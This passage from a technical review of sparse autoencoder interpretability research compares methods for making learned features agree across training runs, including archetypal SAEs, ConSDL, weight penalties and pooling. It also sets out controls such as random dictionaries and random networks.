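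The table shows that a shared start is enough to produce close agreement. Testing whether the constraint itself helps requires different starts for both types of SAE. Brzozowski and Chung trained such pairs on Pythia and tracked the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. This distance ended at about 0.17 for the ordinary SAEs. For the archetypal SAEs, which now started from random weights instead of the identity matrix, it fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, even though both runs still used the same centroids, which should have helped them agree.

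This is good evidence against the original explanation, but the experiment used only 50 million tokens, or about 24,000 steps, and agreement between seeds can keep rising for much longer. The archetypal SAEs may converge more slowly. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training or other settings could change the ranking, and they tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model. Their archetypal SAE also agreed much less on the rabbit images than the original had on the full image collection, where its cosine was 0.927, a distance of 0.073.

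A more direct test would give each run its own centroids, computed from a separate data sample with a separate k-means seed. Fel and colleagues report a similar trend when 5% or 10% of the data changes, but this tests the constraint only if the centroids are recomputed for each version of the data.

Some of the evidence for archetypal SAEs does not depend on agreement. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94% accurate and the TopK SAE 81%. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about such benefits. Here too, the right comparison would be an ordinary SAE initialized at the centroids, since the initialization could also explain this advantage.

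Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the cosine itself. If all activations share a large average vector, their centroids point in roughly the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia, and subtracting the mean reduced both to almost zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean in their own experiments, so this effect cannot explain the results in the table.

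### Better coefficients

Other remedies leave the directions free and change how the SAE computes its coefficients. Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, one for each obstacle they had identified. They allowed negative coefficients, penalized overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and had the encoder revise its coefficients five times instead of computing them in one step.

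The penalty for a set $S$ of directions is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines between the directions in $S$. Two directions with cosine $c$ have the eigenvalues $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so their penalty is $c^2$. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For each input, $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest coefficients before TopK removes half of them.

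The next table gives results on Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change to the row above. Overlap is the number of matched features active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

| | Agreement of directions | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
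| Five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The simplest change raised agreement the most, but it also raised reconstruction error by 7%. With 40 active features per token, two runs share about 23 at an overlap of 0.40 and about 31 at 0.63. The complete method had the lowest error, but its runs agreed with each other slightly less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE.

On artificial data, the same complete method had reached an agreement of 0.999 with an error of 0.001, so a remedy that nearly solves the problem on artificial data can make it worse on a real network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that on real activations, the main obstacle is now optimization rather than the encoder's ability to represent a good solution.

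In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi and colleagues remove the encoder altogether. Their method, ConSDL, finds the coefficients for each activation $x$ with a separate small optimization:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wa - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The penalty selects a few active features but makes their coefficients too small. Suppose $x$ lies along a single direction with a true coefficient of 5, and $\lambda = 1$. The minimum of $\tfrac{1}{2}(5 - a)^2 + a$ is at $a = 4$. ConSDL therefore keeps the selected features and refits their coefficients without the penalty, which restores the value of 5. It then updates the dictionary and repeats the procedure on new data. Another penalty makes very similar directions less likely to be active on the same input.

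An experiment on artificial data suggests that ordinary encoders are a weak point. Choi and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, kept its dictionary fixed, and replaced the encoder's coefficients with optimized ones. This raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. Optimizing the coefficients hardly helped the SAE with 12,288 features, which had learned a poor dictionary.

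On four vision and language models, ConSDL had an average dictionary agreement of 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average of six other types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. Coefficient agreement improved more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best. Reconstruction was about as good as with the other types. The main drawback is the computation required, since every activation needs its own optimization. Choi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

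In one of their control experiments, removing the penalty on similar directions raised agreement but produced a worse dictionary. Agreement on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were near-copies of others, compared with one in the complete method.

Copies of a feature can raise the score. Suppose every run finds one easy feature exactly, while all other features match at 0.5. A dictionary of ten different features would score 0.55. If each run instead stored six copies of the easy feature and four others, the score would be 0.80, although each dictionary would contain only five different features. Consistent with this, agreement fell for the version without the penalty when Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates.

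### Limits on the weights

Another option, which takes less compute, is to add an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. This can raise agreement between runs because some weights hardly affect reconstruction. If activations never vary along some direction, the encoder's weights along it contribute the same amount for every input and can keep their random starting values. The penalty shrinks these weights toward zero in every run.

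*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests this on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. A small L2 penalty increased the fraction of features shared across three seeds. It also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, in which a researcher changes a model's behaviour by activating a feature. The average score of the features' descriptions hardly changed. The improvement in steering is useful evidence because it does not depend on comparing runs.

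On images of handwritten digits, agreement rose sharply, but only when the researchers combined the L2 penalty with directions of length 1 and tied initialization, so the rise can't be attributed to the L2 penalty alone. Tied initialization usually means that the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder within the same SAE, which does not give two runs the same start.

*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be exactly 1 throughout training. An input equal to the feature's direction then gives the correct coefficient of 1, apart from the bias. In ordinary SAEs, many features have inner products close to 1 without this constraint, but a substantial fraction have inner products near 0, and those features tend to be uninterpretable.

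Brzozowski and Chung report better reconstruction, almost no dead features and significantly higher agreement between seeds, with no new setting to tune. The rule still allows different encoders for the same decoder direction. In the earlier example of two runs that shared a decoder direction, both encoders satisfy the rule, although their cosine similarity is only 0.28.

### Learning from several runs at once

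In 2024, before most of these remedies, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tried rewarding agreement directly. They trained $N$ SAEs in parallel and added this penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \text{MMCS}(W_i, W_j)\right)$$

MMCS is the nearest-neighbour score described earlier, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Marks and colleagues also restarted any SAE that had too many inactive features early in training. On GPT-2, the combined method reduced reconstruction error by up to 21%, though they trained these SAEs on only 2 million tokens. On artificial data, restarting alone gave an error within 2.4% of the combined method's, so the penalty on disagreement added little to reconstruction there.

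Agreement between SAEs trained this way is not evidence that their features are real, because the loss rewards agreement. A fair test would be to train two separate groups of SAEs and compare features across the groups.

Marks and colleagues based the method on the idea that a feature found by two independent SAEs is more likely to be real. They tested this on artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. A feature's similarity to its counterpart in the other run had a correlation of 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. But most runs contained a small cluster of features, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that closely matched features in the other run and resembled no true feature. A check on agreement alone would have accepted these false features, though they were active so rarely that a check on activity would have flagged them.

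Gerasimov and colleagues combine runs after training. They collect the features of several independent SAEs and drop any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one they have already kept. They then estimate how often each remaining feature reappears, start a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same short training. The table compares the SAE built from the most frequent features with an ordinary TopK SAE on four standard tests.

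| | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing misleading correlations | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The drop of 0.017 on the last test is probably too small to matter, since it is well within the noise Chanin measured on a similar version of that test.

Pooling requires training several full SAEs to get one, and by design it favours features that reappear across runs. Testing whether the pooled dictionary is itself reproducible would require building two from separate sets of runs and comparing them. The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

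Changing the type of SAE can achieve part of the gain in a single run. On GPT-2, a JumpReLU SAE with about 93 active features explained 90.2% of the variance, the same as a TopK SAE with 80, but 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE. Giving more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction much worse.

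### What random dictionaries and random networks can achieve

Two runs that kept the same random dictionary throughout would agree perfectly in direction while learning nothing about the directions in the data. The usual quality tests might not reveal this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. One keeps the decoder fixed at its random starting values, another keeps the encoder fixed, and a third lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

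The restricted SAEs were almost as interpretable as trained ones and nearly as good at detecting known concepts, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72. Much of this success depends on letting the directions move a little. With a completely fixed decoder, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 79% with limited movement and 85% after normal training. It was also clearly worse at editing the model's behaviour, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

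Two runs that share a starting point and move only a limited distance from it would also agree misleadingly well. Suppose each run moves a direction until its cosine with the start is 0.8, and the two changes are unrelated. In a space with many dimensions, the final directions would have a cosine of about $0.8^2 = 0.64$. For unrelated dictionaries of this size on Gemma 2 2B, even the best match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.10.

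Ordinary training may have a similar effect. The limit in the restricted SAEs was based on an observation that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to their initial values. Two ordinary SAEs trained from the same seed could therefore resemble each other partly because of their shared initialization, even without the limit.

Such traces could explain how the shared seed contributes to the matches between layers in Gemma Scope, as Paulo and Belrose suspect it does. Training each layer's SAEs from a different seed would show how much the seed matters. Some matches between layers are probably real. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features with a match in the next layer are mostly ones that also reappear across seeds, whereas traces of a shared start would be just as likely to produce matches among unstable features.

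The network itself can also be random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features. On Pythia-6.9B, the descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for the trained model. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

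A random network can have interpretable features because it still gives each word its own pattern of activations. Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector in a control run, and the scores fell almost to chance. Most features of the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

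SAEs trained on a random network could therefore agree on features that come from the text rather than anything the network has learned. This did not happen in the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, although many descriptions of its unstable features still scored highly. Of the two measures, only agreement between seeds distinguished the trained network from the random one in this case.

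### Controls for a claim of improved stability

A weak baseline can make almost any remedy look effective. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had an agreement of 0.54 in the experiments by Fel and colleagues but 0.84 in those by Nelson and colleagues. This difference between two ordinary SAEs is larger than the gain from most of the remedies. The dictionaries differed in size and sparsity, among other things, and Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends strongly on training details.

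A convincing comparison therefore needs several controls:

- **Independent starts.** Each run should have its own random values for everything that affects the dictionary, including centroids and other precomputed parts. Measuring agreement before the first training step will reveal a shared start.
- **One change at a time.** An ordinary SAE should receive each part of the remedy separately, as in the test with the k-means start.
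- **Equal conditions.** Both methods should have the same dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training, and the report should include reconstruction error.
- **A clean score.** Dead features and duplicates should not count, and researchers should subtract any large shared mean before using cosines.
- **Separate groups.** If a method lets runs influence each other, the comparison should be between runs that had no contact.
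- **A random network.** If agreement is just as high on a network with random weights, it says little about what the trained network has learned.

Agreement rises temporarily after dead features are revived, which is a reason to measure it throughout training, as Brzozowski and Chung did, rather than at a single point.

### The case for consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues want researchers to measure consistency routinely, so later work can build on features that earlier work found. If a feature exists in only one training run, another team cannot check a claim about it without the original SAE.

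Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum", and geometry supports this. If two runs each have a direction within 20° of a true feature, the two directions can be at most 40° apart, which is a cosine of at least 0.77. If they are 60° apart, at least one must be 30° or more from the true feature. Two accurate dictionaries must therefore agree, although runs can also agree on false features.

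Nelson and colleagues assume that there is one correct set of directions when they write that two SAEs suggesting different mechanisms cannot both be right. But both can be right when a concept needs several directions, and it is then reasonable to demand consistency only of the space those directions span.

Across Choi and colleagues' artificial datasets, dictionaries that agreed more with each other were also closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that agreement is a useful guide to the truth. But the datasets ranged from easy to very hard, and an easy dataset raises both agreement and closeness to the truth, so the correlation is weaker evidence about which of two methods is better on the same data. In Song's experiment with grouped features, agreement between runs improved but closeness to the truth did not. Choi and colleagues say that consistency does not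 establish recovery of the truth and recommend it as one measure among several.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly recommends reporting stability across seeds together with the shares of dead and duplicate features, and testing what happens when a researcher removes a feature or activates it alone. It also advises researchers to present an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the network's true features.
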